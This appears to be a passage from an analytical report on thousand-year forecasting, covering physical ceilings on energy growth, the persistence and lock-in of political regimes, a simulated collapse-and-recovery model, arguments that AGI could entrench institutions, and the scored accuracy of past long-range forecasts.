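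None of the ten scenarios continues the present trend. Growth of 2% a year for a thousand years would bring energy use to about 3 × 10²⁹ joules a year, 30,000 times the highest scenario. Whether it is reasonable to leave out such growth depends largely on physics.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the planet is losing as much as it gains. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe this with a simple energy balance. With their values for sunlight and for how much of it the Earth reflects, it comes to

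T / T₀ = (1 + Q / 238)^¼

Here T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin or 15°C, and T is the temperature with it. Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units.

Waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, so it warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam consider two danger points. Rapid warming of 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and at 42°C the planet could start losing its oceans to space.

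Reaching 6°C takes about 20 watts per square metre, 500 times today's waste heat. That is about 620 years away at 1% growth and 310 at 2%. Reaching 42°C takes about 170 watts, which is 840 years away at 1% and 420 at 2%. Nachtrieb and Smith use a more extreme limit, the boiling point of water. Reaching it takes about 40 times as much heat as reaching 6°C, but they find it is only 1,000 years away at 1% growth.

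The model is crude, but that hardly affects the dates. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, and it gave 0.36°C of warming where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Even if the true warming is 50% greater than the model predicts, energy use growing at 1% a year reaches the danger points only about 40 years sooner.

Their conclusion that a civilisation on an Earth-like planet can reach only 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale before the planet becomes uninhabitable looks wrong. A level of 0.9 means 2 watts per square metre, which by their own equation warms the Earth by only 0.6°C. Their danger points of 6°C and 42°C correspond to about 1.0 and 1.1. The lower figures probably come from a mistake in units. Their limit on waste heat is the difference between the most and the least sunlight that a habitable planet can receive. For a star like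 the Sun, that difference is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 times the sunlight the Earth receives, depending on how strictly one defines habitable, and reading those numbers as watts per square metre gives 0.85 to 0.89. Correcting the mistake raises the limit considerably, but at 2% growth a civilisation would reach it only a century or two later.

Solar power helps somewhat, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. For perfectly black panels, this extra heat is about 30% of the energy collected, which postpones each danger point by 120 years at 1% growth. Solar power on Earth is also limited, because the planet intercepts only 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. Collecting more in space and beaming it down would add heat again.

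Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI, the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. But their calculation applies the 15% to all energy use, and AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is well under 1% of total energy use worldwide. If only AI's energy use grew by 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to match today's total, and boiling would be more than a century away. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth sooner, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data.

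These limits apply only to energy that people release on Earth. Balbi and Lingam see three broad outcomes for a growing civilisation: it makes its planet uninhabitable, it stops growing, or it moves its energy use into space. They also mention shading the planet to offset the heat. They support the second outcome by pointing out that five of the ten scenarios have zero growth. That count is not evidence for the outcome, because Haqq-Misra and colleagues did not choose their scenarios to represent how likely each outcome is.

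### The Sun's output

The Deus Ex Machina scenario depends on moving into space. It uses almost twice as much energy as all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. If its inhabitants released that energy on Earth, the waste heat would average more than 600 watts per square metre, far beyond both danger points. Its energy use is about 30 times the Type I threshold of 10¹⁶ watts, although Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe it as having only just reached Type I. They equate Type I with the sunlight reaching the Earth, which is about 17 times that threshold.

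In the other nine scenarios, warming from waste heat would stay below the 6°C limit even if people used all their energy on Earth. In the Sword of Damocles scenario, it would be less than half a degree.

For a civilisation spread around the solar system, the next limit on energy use is the Sun's total output of 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Starting from today's energy use, humanity would reach it in about 3,100 years at 1% annual growth or 1,500 at 2%. *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024) treats the Kardashev scale as a set of such limits. The scale's levels give the most starlight a civilisation could collect from a planet, a star system or a galaxy. No real civilisation could quite reach them because some useful energy is always lost.

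Those losses have little effect on the dates. At 1% growth, a civilisation that could capture only half the Sun's light would reach its ceiling just 70 years earlier.

The ceiling also depends on technology. Over its lifetime, the Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis speculate that a civilisation might take energy directly from a star's matter. Converting the Sun's entire mass over 10 billion years would supply about 1,500 times its present output, but energy use growing at 1% a year would reach that level about 730 years after it matched the Sun's present output.

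In the ten scenarios, energy use also rises much more slowly than the amount of space people occupy, and the paper suggests that real civilisations might follow the same pattern. This is weak evidence, because the pattern reflects the populations and territories that the scenario team chose. The paper acknowledges that it may be biased in this way.

### The speed of light

Beyond the solar system, growth depends on reaching new stars. Suppose a civilisation occupies a sphere of radius R in which stars are evenly spread. Its energy supply is proportional to R³, so if the edge moves outwards at speed v,

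growth rate of energy supply = 3v / R

Nothing can travel faster than light, so the sphere's radius can grow by at most one light year per year. Energy use therefore can't grow by more than 1% a year once the radius is 300 light years, or 0.1% a year at 3,000 light years. Using the density of stars near the Sun, Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 1% a year would reach this limit after about 4,400 years. Their formula gives about 2,100 years for growth of 2% a year.

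After that, energy supply can grow only as the cube of the radius. In the next thousand years, the radius could increase from 300 to 1,300 light years, which would multiply the supply by 81. Growth of 1% a year would multiply it by 22,000. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) also uses a sphere growing at a fixed fraction of the speed of light, for civilisations that spread between galaxies. Inside a flat galaxy, growth would eventually be even slower, because a large enough sphere extends beyond the disc where most of the stars are.

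Kardashev ignored this limit when he estimated that matching a galaxy's output would take 5,800 years. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) gives the width of our galaxy's disc as about 100,000 light years and concludes that nobody could use up its resources in less than 100,000 years. The far edge is only about 75,000 light years from us, but Kardashev's figure is still too short by a factor of more than ten. In 5,800 years, even light would reach only about 1% of the disc. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) calculates that crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years. To grow from one star's output to that of 10¹¹ stars in that time, energy use would have to rise by an average of 0.0025% a year, a four-hundredth of Kardashev's rate.

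The greatest possible growth rate falls smoothly as the sphere expands, so a civilisation that reaches this "light cage" could keep growing for a very long time at an ever lower rate. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an argument by Colin McInnes that such a civilisation must either collapse or agree to stop growing, but the geometry doesn't require either.

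Slower growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors. If one forecaster expects expansion at a tenth of the speed of light and another at a fifth, their estimates of energy supply differ by a factor of eight after both 10,000 and 50,000 years, provided stars are evenly spread. Forecasts of 1% and 2% annual exponential growth would differ after 50,000 years by a factor with more than 200 digits.

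### How much the ceilings narrow the range

Gurovich argues that three independent lines of evidence count against civilisations ever using the whole output of a star: the record of energy use, the waste-heat limit, and the losses in collecting starlight. They are less independent than Gurovich suggests, because the energy record can't rule out exponential growth without the waste-heat limit. That limit applies only on a planet, and the losses in collecting starlight only slightly reduce the maximum energy available. Together, the three make a strong case that energy use on Earth can't keep growing by 2% a year for a thousand years. The case against such growth in space is much weaker, and Gurovich accepts that expansion beyond Earth could make it possible again.

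Over a thousand years, each ceiling rules out average growth above a certain rate.

| Ceiling | Energy use (joules a year) | Average growth that reaches it in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | 3 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42°C | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% |
| All the sunlight the Earth intercepts | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 3.1% |

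If people stay on Earth, the 6°C limit rules out the present growth rate and allows only growth rates below 0.6%. Energy use in the lowest scenario, Living with the Land, is 10,000 times below that limit. If people can move their energy use into space, the limit is ten orders of magnitude higher, and energy use growing at the present rate stays well below it. The range therefore depends far more on whether people make that move than on the exact value of either limit.

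In the scenarios, energy use often levels off for reasons other than reaching a physical ceiling, so the ceiling is not a good forecast of where it will end up. If energy use always grew until it met a ceiling, uncertainty about the growth rate would affect only when humanity got there. Golden Age settles at about 1/400 of the 6°C limit, in a society that doesn't want technology to overwhelm people's lives. In Out of Eden, the people who stay on Earth set their own limits to growth. Deus Ex Machina uses thousands of times more energy than either. All three futures are physically possible, and the physics gives no reason to think that any of them is more likely than the others.

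## Governments and institutions over a thousand years

How much energy people will use in a thousand years depends partly on how they govern themselves, which is also hard to forecast. An energy forecast can be wrong by a factor of a million, but the error in a forecast of government is limited because there are only a few kinds of regime to choose from, such as rule by one, few, all or none, the categories behind the ten scenarios. The further ahead the forecast goes, the less today's regime helps predict the future one, until it is almost no help at all.

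### How today's regime stops mattering

Suppose a country's regime has a *half-life* of 50 years, meaning that it has an even chance of ending in any 50-year period. Suppose also that the next regime doesn't depend on the last one and has a 40% chance of being rule by all. The chance that the country has rule by all after t years is then

0.4 + (S − 0.4) × ½^(t/50)

where S is 1 if the country has rule by all today and 0 if it doesn't.

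| Years ahead | Chance of rule by all, if the country has it today | Chance if it doesn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| 100 | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| 200 | 44% | 38% | 6 points |
| 500 | 40.06% | 39.96% | 0.1 points |

The gap measures how much it helps to know today's regime. It halves every 50 years, so only about 0.1% of it is left after 500 years. By then both columns have reached the long-run distribution, in which rule by all makes up 40% of regimes, whatever regime the country started with.

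An error in the half-life has little effect on long-range forecasts. If the half-life were 100 years, the gap after 500 years would still be only 3 points. But an error in the long-run distribution does not shrink with time. If the true share of rule by all is 20%, a forecast that uses 40% will be 20 points too high for every distant date.

The forecaster also has to assume that the long-run distribution stays fixed. Someone in 1700 who counted the regimes of the previous two thousand years would have put the chance of mass democracy close to zero. The assumption fails in the way Lorenz described, when a system keeps one set of statistics for centuries and then switches to another.

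Forecasts for many countries together can be more precise than forecasts for one. If 200 countries changed regime independently, about 80 would have rule by all at any distant date, and the number would be between 66 and 94 about 95% of the time. Real countries influence each other, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989, so the true range is wider. A single world government would remove this advantage, because there would be no other countries to average over.

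### Lock-in

All of this assumes that every regime eventually ends. *Lock-in* is entry into a state that, once reached, is never or almost never left. If the chance of entering such a state is h each year, the chance of having entered it after T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of lock-in | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
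| 0.2% | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% |

If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of lock-in at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.2%, their estimates of the chance that it has happened differ by 9 percentage points after a century and 23 after a millennium. The gap peaks at 25 points after about 700 years and then shrinks, because both come to expect that lock-in has happened. The ratio between their estimates of the chance that it *hasn't* happened keeps growing, and reaches about 150 after 5,000 years. A gap of 0.1 percentage points in a growth forecast compounds in the same way.

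If there are two possible permanent states, the forecaster also needs to know which one comes first. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent democracy and a 0.05% chance of entering a permanent dictatorship. Democracy is always twice as likely to come next, so the probability that it eventually prevails is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or two-thirds. If both chances were ten times as high, lock-in would typically come after about 46 years instead of 460, but democracy would still prevail two times out of three. If instead the chance of dictatorship doubled to 0.1% and the chance of democracy stayed the same, the two would be equally likely to prevail. Lock-in therefore comes sooner when the sum of the two chances is higher, but which state prevails depends only on their ratio.

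In practice, it would be hard to tell a permanent state from one that merely lasts a very long time. Suppose society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state and, once there, a 0.01% chance each year of leaving it. After a thousand years, society has a 61% chance of being in that state, compared with 63% if leaving were impossible. The difference would be clearer over 100,000 years, because society would be in the state 91% of the time and would have left and re-entered it several times.

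### How long states last

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, with an average of about 220 years. Under this curve, which is *memoryless*, an empire that has lasted 200 years is as likely to end within a year as one that has lasted 20.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) supports this result with a larger sample of 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the median should be about 207 years, and it was 210. About 3.5% of the empires, or six of the 168, should have lasted a thousand years, and five did. A formal test found no significant departure from the exponential distribution, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti took the distribution's average from the same data.

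Most of these empires also ended with little warning. As a rough measure of size, Ciliberti counted how many modern countries each empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest extent and stayed there until they fell. Only the longer-lived ones tended to shrink first, over about the last fifth of their existence.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that states do age. It used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The study covered 324 premodern states over five millennia and found similar patterns in Europe, China and the Americas, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The team suggests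 that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people could weaken a state over time. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* also found ageing in civilisations that existed between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE.

The disagreement matters more for forecasts of a few decades than for a thousand years. Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending rises steadily from zero to 0.6% over its first 200 years and then stays there. Its average lifetime is about 258 years. The table compares it with a state that has the same average lifetime but a constant yearly risk.

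| Chance of surviving | Ageless state | Ageing state |
|---|---|---|
| The next 50 years, at age 10 | 82% | 95% |
| The next 50 years, at age 300 | 82% | 74% |
| A thousand years from its founding | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Either way, a new state is very unlikely to last a thousand years. The political scientist Rein Taagepera, whose data Arbesman used, notes that few states or empires ever have.

The answer also depends on what researchers count as a state and as its end. Luke Kemp, a co-author of the ageing study, compiled dates for more than 440 states in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). He describes the dates as rough because the fall of a state can take decades. An "end" may be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Kemp left out 30 cases because it was unclear whether they were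 states or when they began and ended. Two of these, Elam and Venice, are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. Ciliberti's source also treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Choices like these could create or hide an ageing effect.

A more basic problem for forecasting regimes is that a state and its kind of government can have very different lifetimes. Chinese dynasties rarely lasted more than 300 years, but an emperor ruled China for most of the time from 221 BCE to 1912. A forecaster in the year 1000 could not have named the dynasty of 1800 but could easily have guessed that there would be an emperor. France shows the opposite pattern. It has remained one country since 1789 but has changed its form of government many times. The calculation above therefore can't use the average lifetime of empires as its half-life.

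Applying these results to the whole world today is also risky. Tim Lenton, another co-author, says in the university's press release that the findings increase the systemic and existential risks we face. But the study covers individual premodern states, most of which had neighbours that could conquer or replace them. Global society has only one history, still under way, so nobody can do a survival analysis of it.

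### Whether old institutions still shape the present

If institutions leave marks that outlast the states that created them, today's institutions might help to predict the distant future. Many economists have looked for such marks, and some report that places where European settlers died in large numbers have worse institutions today, that German towns with medieval pogroms later gave more support to the Nazis, or that districts of Peru where the Spanish used forced labour are still poorer. If these results are right, some differences between places have lasted for centuries.

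The economist Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind this research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). The studies compare places, and nearby places tend to be alike. If northern Italy is richer than the south, anything that varies from north to south will correlate with wealth, whether or not it affects wealth. Neighbouring towns also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated towns.

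In a later paper of the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) showed how large the problem can be by simulating 250 towns scattered over a square, each with a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Neighbouring towns had similar values, but the historical and modern values were unrelated. Conley and Kelly then ran the usual test for a connection, which divides the estimated effect by its standard error. Researchers normally treat a result above 2 as significant, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. The result was above 2 in 38% of the simulations and above 4 in 8%. With this much similarity between neighbours, the 250 towns give about as much information about an average as 12 unrelated towns would.

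The pair then reanalysed one of the main results from each of 30 published studies. In the original papers, most of these results had odds of a thousand to one or better against chance. When the pair added simple controls for geography, 11 of the 30 were no longer significant. When they also corrected for the similarity between neighbours, only 2 were significant at the 5% level. One or two would be expected to reach that level by chance even if none of the 30 effects existed.

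The past may still have an effect. The correction divides each map into a few large regions, usually four, so only a strong and consistent effect can pass. Real historical influences often follow geography too, so controlling for geography removes some of the evidence for them. Conley and Kelly conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

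Long-range forecasters therefore don't know how quickly institutional differences fade. Even if every persistence study were sound, together they would overstate how long differences last, because researchers tend to study the ones that survived and rarely write about, for example, a medieval boundary that makes no difference today.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

There is so little evidence on how institutions behave over a thousand years that some researchers explore the question with invented values. In another paper titled *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2026), Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis simulated how civilisations in the ten scenarios collapse and recover.

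Each civilisation has a level of technology and a stock of resources. Each year it is active, its technology rises and its stock falls, both by fixed amounts. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, and the chance of disaster is the same every year. A collapse destroys part of its technology and all its remaining resources. The civilisation stays inactive for some decades, then regains a fraction of its original stock, and the process starts again.

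The team assumed that the type of government affects how badly a civilisation collapses and how well it recovers.

| Government | Technology that survives a collapse | Years of inactivity | Share of original resources regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by one | 50–70% | 40–60 | 10–20% |
| Rule by few | 20–60% | 50–100 | 10–35% |
| Rule by all | 30–100% | 0–70 | 20–100% |

The reasoning is that an autocrat can organise rebuilding quickly, a small group of rivals coordinates badly, and a society with widely spread power has more backups. Each of these claims is plausible, but nobody has measured the values. Blanco and colleagues state that these values are assumptions, chosen to be consistent with one another and to produce contrasting futures.

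They ran each scenario 200 times over 1,000 years, with small random changes to most of the values.

| Scenario | Rule by | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | few | 6.6 | 38% |
| Restoration | all | 7.5 | 57% |
| Ouroboros | few | about 2 | 87% |
| Deus Ex Machina | all | about 1.5 | 91% |
| Transhumanism | all | none in two-thirds of runs | 99% |
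| Golden Age, Out of Eden | all | 0 | 100% |

Big Brother is Watching, the only scenario with rule by one, had the most collapses, at nearly ten.

Both ends of the range from 38% to 100% follow almost directly from the assumptions. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because the team set their resource use and their risk of disaster to zero. In Living with the Land, the civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. It is then inactive for 100 years, regains 60 units, uses them up in 24 years and collapses again. This cycle repeats, so the civilisation is active for 384 of the 1,000 years, or 38%. In a longer simulation, the share would fall towards 24 years in every 124, or 19%.

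The scenario's results also depend heavily on the chosen values. It describes people living simply with little impact on nature, yet the team gave it the fastest resource use of all ten scenarios. If it used 1.3 units a year, as Ouroboros does, it would be active about 60% of the time.

The random changes don't capture this kind of uncertainty. The team varied the starting resources and their rate of use by about 5%, which is very little for quantities that nobody has measured. The runs of a scenario therefore tend to be similar, and we can learn almost nothing from their spread about how wrong the scenario's values might be.

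When the team varied one value at a time, they found sharp thresholds where small changes in resource use, or in the share of resources regained, could move a civilisation from mostly inactive to mostly active. Changes far from a threshold did little. If real societies behaved this way, modest investments in recovery could make a large difference. Blanco and colleagues give the example of the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million seed samples that survivors could use to restart farming.

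Some of these thresholds come from stopping the simulation at 1,000 years. Ouroboros starts with 800 units, so it avoids collapse during the simulation if it uses less than 0.8 a year. Over 10,000 years it would have to use less than 0.08. If it regains 60% of its resources after the first collapse, it collapses only once in the simulation, but the second collapse would come about 50 years after the simulation ends.

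The simulation gives little support for two of the paper's other suggestions: that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as preventing disasters, and that a civilisation's fate depends less on luck than on design. The team set the risk of disaster to zero in five of the ten scenarios, which removes most of the luck. It also tested a 25-fold range of resource use but no yearly risk of disaster above 0.5%, and the comparison between the two depends on those ranges. In the Sword of Damocles scenario, which already had the 0.5% risk, disasters mattered most.

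The simulation is also limited because technology doesn't affect resources or the chance of collapse. One of the three differences between governments is how much technology survives a collapse, and this difference therefore can't change how long a civilisation stays active. A civilisation can also recover from every collapse, however severe, so the simulation can't represent extinction or lock-in.

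### Could AI make institutions permanent?

The main argument that lock-in could happen soon involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made this argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*, and the philosopher William MacAskill restated and extended it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

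They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. This is a little broader than a state that society never leaves, because it includes a civilisation that can only repeat the same cycle of boom and bust. The example of the two permanent states also fits the definition, since a forecaster initially gives democracy a two-thirds chance in the distant future, and that chance becomes 100% or zero once society enters either state.

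The argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Past regimes changed because leaders died, later generations had different values, and rebels, rivals or unexpected events disrupted their plans.
2. An AGI could keep the same goals for as long as it runs.
3. With enough power, it could enforce those goals throughout a country.
4. No outside force would overthrow it.
5. People with enough power will choose to set up such a system.

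The first premise is a reply to the objection that history has always been in flux. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, but not that history will settle. We know that roulette wheels slow down only because we have watched them do so, and we have no other histories to watch.

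Some evidence also suggests that mortality isn't the main reason rulers lose power. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of 10 years. If old age had ended most reigns, the rate should have risen the longer an emperor ruled. So an emperor who never aged would probably still have lost the throne fairly soon. In MacAskill's example of an immortal ruler, Stalin also removes other threats by copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

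The second premise is the most technical. MacAskill describes a government that trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, the government periodically reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. He likens this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

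Exact copying gives an AGI an advantage over human institutions, which have to pass on their goals by teaching them. But copying preserves the AGI, and not necessarily how it will apply the constitution to situations nobody foresaw. To judge a dispute in the year 3000, the original would first have to learn about a thousand years of change, and what it learned might alter its judgement. Copies also protect only against independent failures. If the original misunderstood the constitution, every copy would have the same flaw, and the AGI might still lock in something, but not what its makers intended.

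Enforcement is easier to imagine, because if AIs and robots did the work of soldiers and police, a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of people who might refuse orders. The AGI could also watch for attempts to build disloyal machines. MacAskill adds that such a regime might not need much surveillance, because it could design new AIs, and perhaps eventually children, to support it. But all this would have to be very reliable. A regime would need a yearly risk of failure of about 0.01% to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, which is roughly a thirtieth of the average risk for the empires in Ciliberti's data. For the same chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million.

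A regime that is safe from its own people could still lose a war. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country, company or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI. If none does, a country could lock in its own institutions and keep its share of the world, or rival powers could sign a treaty that AGIs enforce on both sides. Such a treaty would require each side to verify what the other's AIs will do, which MacAskill says depends on future advances in understanding how AIs work. He expects surprises to become rarer once people have discovered nearly every useful technology, but that could take a very long time. Until then, a rival might find a weapon that the regime has no defence against.

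Whether anyone would choose lock-in depends more on politics than on technology. Rulers have often wanted their systems to last forever, and some countries have constitutional clauses that no amendment can change. But a ruler who expects to learn more later has a reason to keep options open. MacAskill's definition of lock-in includes cases where those in power could change course at any time but never do. Such lock-in lasts only as long as they keep making the same choice.

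The five premises support one another, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. For example, an AGI able to keep its goals stable would also be better at enforcing them. But the argument needs all five in some form. MacAskill says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. He estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model or data set. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

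Lock-in might also happen gradually. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the idea that a short period of entrenched power can lead to a longer one. A government that is secure for ten years could use them to find ways to stay secure for the next fifty. Suppose its risk of losing power starts at 2% a year and halves every 20 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.58 over all future years, and the chance that it never loses power is e^(−0.58), or 56%. If the risk stayed at 2%, the regime would almost certainly be gone within a few centuries. The idea depends on the risk continuing to fall as a regime gets older, but in the studies of past states and empires, the risk was either constant or rose with age.

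## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to check, including ones from the 1960s about the year 2000 and ones from 1997 about 2022. Their accuracy varied widely by subject, and none of the evidence covers forecasts made more than about 50 years ahead.

### Why the record is hard to read

Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn very little about accuracy from past forecasting exercises. Vague wording and missing probabilities were part of the problem, but some precise forecasts are also hard to check. In 1980, for example, someone forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. It is unclear what counts as a city, and the two sources that researchers found had no figures for 2000 itself.

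Another difficulty is judging how hard a forecast was. Forecasters can get a high score by making only easy forecasts, so a fair test compares their forecasts with a *baseline*, a simple rule that anyone could have followed. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 10 more than the actual figure of about 370. Assuming no change from 1972 would have given an error of more than 40, and extending a straight line through the measurements of the 1960s would have given an error of almost 20, so the forecast was better than both baselines. But many old forecasts concern things that nobody had measured, such as "high-IQ machines", and have no obvious baseline.

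Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that many exercises had no plan for checking the results. As far as he could tell, the people who ran or funded the studies never scored the forecasts, even in the best-known studies.

Without systematic scoring, believers in long-range forecasting cite predictions that came true, and doubters cite failures. Tarsney, in *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, says that accurate, non-trivial predictions more than a century ahead are very hard to find, while notable failures are relatively easy. This is some evidence against long-range forecasting, but calculating a success rate would require counting all the attempts, including forgotten ones.

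### A population forecast and an energy forecast

One of Muehlhauser's examples of a checkable forecast, made in 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% above the actual figure of roughly 6.15 billion. The forecast implied growth of 1.75% a year from 1975, which was off by 0.13 percentage points. The forecaster had a large advantage, because more than half of the people alive in 2000 had been born by 1980.

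That advantage disappears over longer periods. Extending the same growth rate to 2025 would have given a world population of 9.8 billion, about 20% above the actual 8.2 billion. The error over 50 years would have been about six times the error over 25 years, because birth rates fell and growth slowed.

The 1967 energy forecast was much less accurate. It predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would rise a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. These figures only make sense for nuclear power, because the six member countries already had far more capacity than that from coal and hydropower. In 2000 the same six countries had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, so the forecast was about four times the actual figure. Its growth-rate error was 4.7 percentage points a year, more than 30 times that of the population forecast. Kardashev's assumption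 about energy growth, by contrast, was too low by a factor of 2.7 after 60 years.

A single forecast on each subject can't show how large errors usually are. But the population forecast was more accurate because most of the adults of 2000 were already alive when it was made, whereas nuclear capacity depended on future costs, elections and accidents.

### Nuclear weapons and state borders

The best evidence on political forecasts comes from a study that Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether a country's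 borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

In 1988, four of the participants were experts on nuclear weapons. In 1997, eleven were experts on nuclear weapons and nine were experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. The team chose questions about things that change slowly but do sometimes change, and left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious.

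The team used the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The baseline in the table assigns every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred by that date. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline was hard to beat.

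| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did better than generalists at every horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. Experts on borders had no advantage over generalists.

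Forecast errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. This was partly because border changes were more common, occurring in 23% of cases within 25 years, against 12% for nuclear weapons. Brier scores tend to be worse when outcomes are closer to evenly split. But borders were also harder to forecast relative to the baseline. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half the baseline's, while both groups forecasting borders had errors only about an eighth below it.

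A second measure, which doesn't depend on how common the events are, also shows a faster decline for borders. It is how often a forecast for a case where the event happened had a higher probability than a forecast for a case where it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that nuclear experts scored 98% at 5 years and 97% at 25, while generalists fell from 93% to 89%. For borders, the score fell from 86% to 75%.

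That second paper is a reply to three political scientists. One of them, Daniel Treisman, argued that long-range forecasting works when the causes are regular, and that expertise helps most when they are also not obvious. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and an expert can check for each of them. Borders change for many reasons, and few people know the politics of both Sri Lanka and Quebec. This explanation fits the results, but Treisman proposed it after seeing them.

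Etel Solingen suggested that generalists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons because they assumed that any threatened country would want a bomb and neglected the sanctions and domestic politics that often stop countries from building one. Tetlock and colleagues found some support for this. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance, against 6% from experts, and Japan 10% against 5%. But generalists also gave higher chances, averaging 8% against 4%, in twelve other cases where this theory predicts no particular danger. They gave lower chances than experts to all three countries that did acquire nuclear weapons. Generalists may simply have been less sure which countries to worry about.

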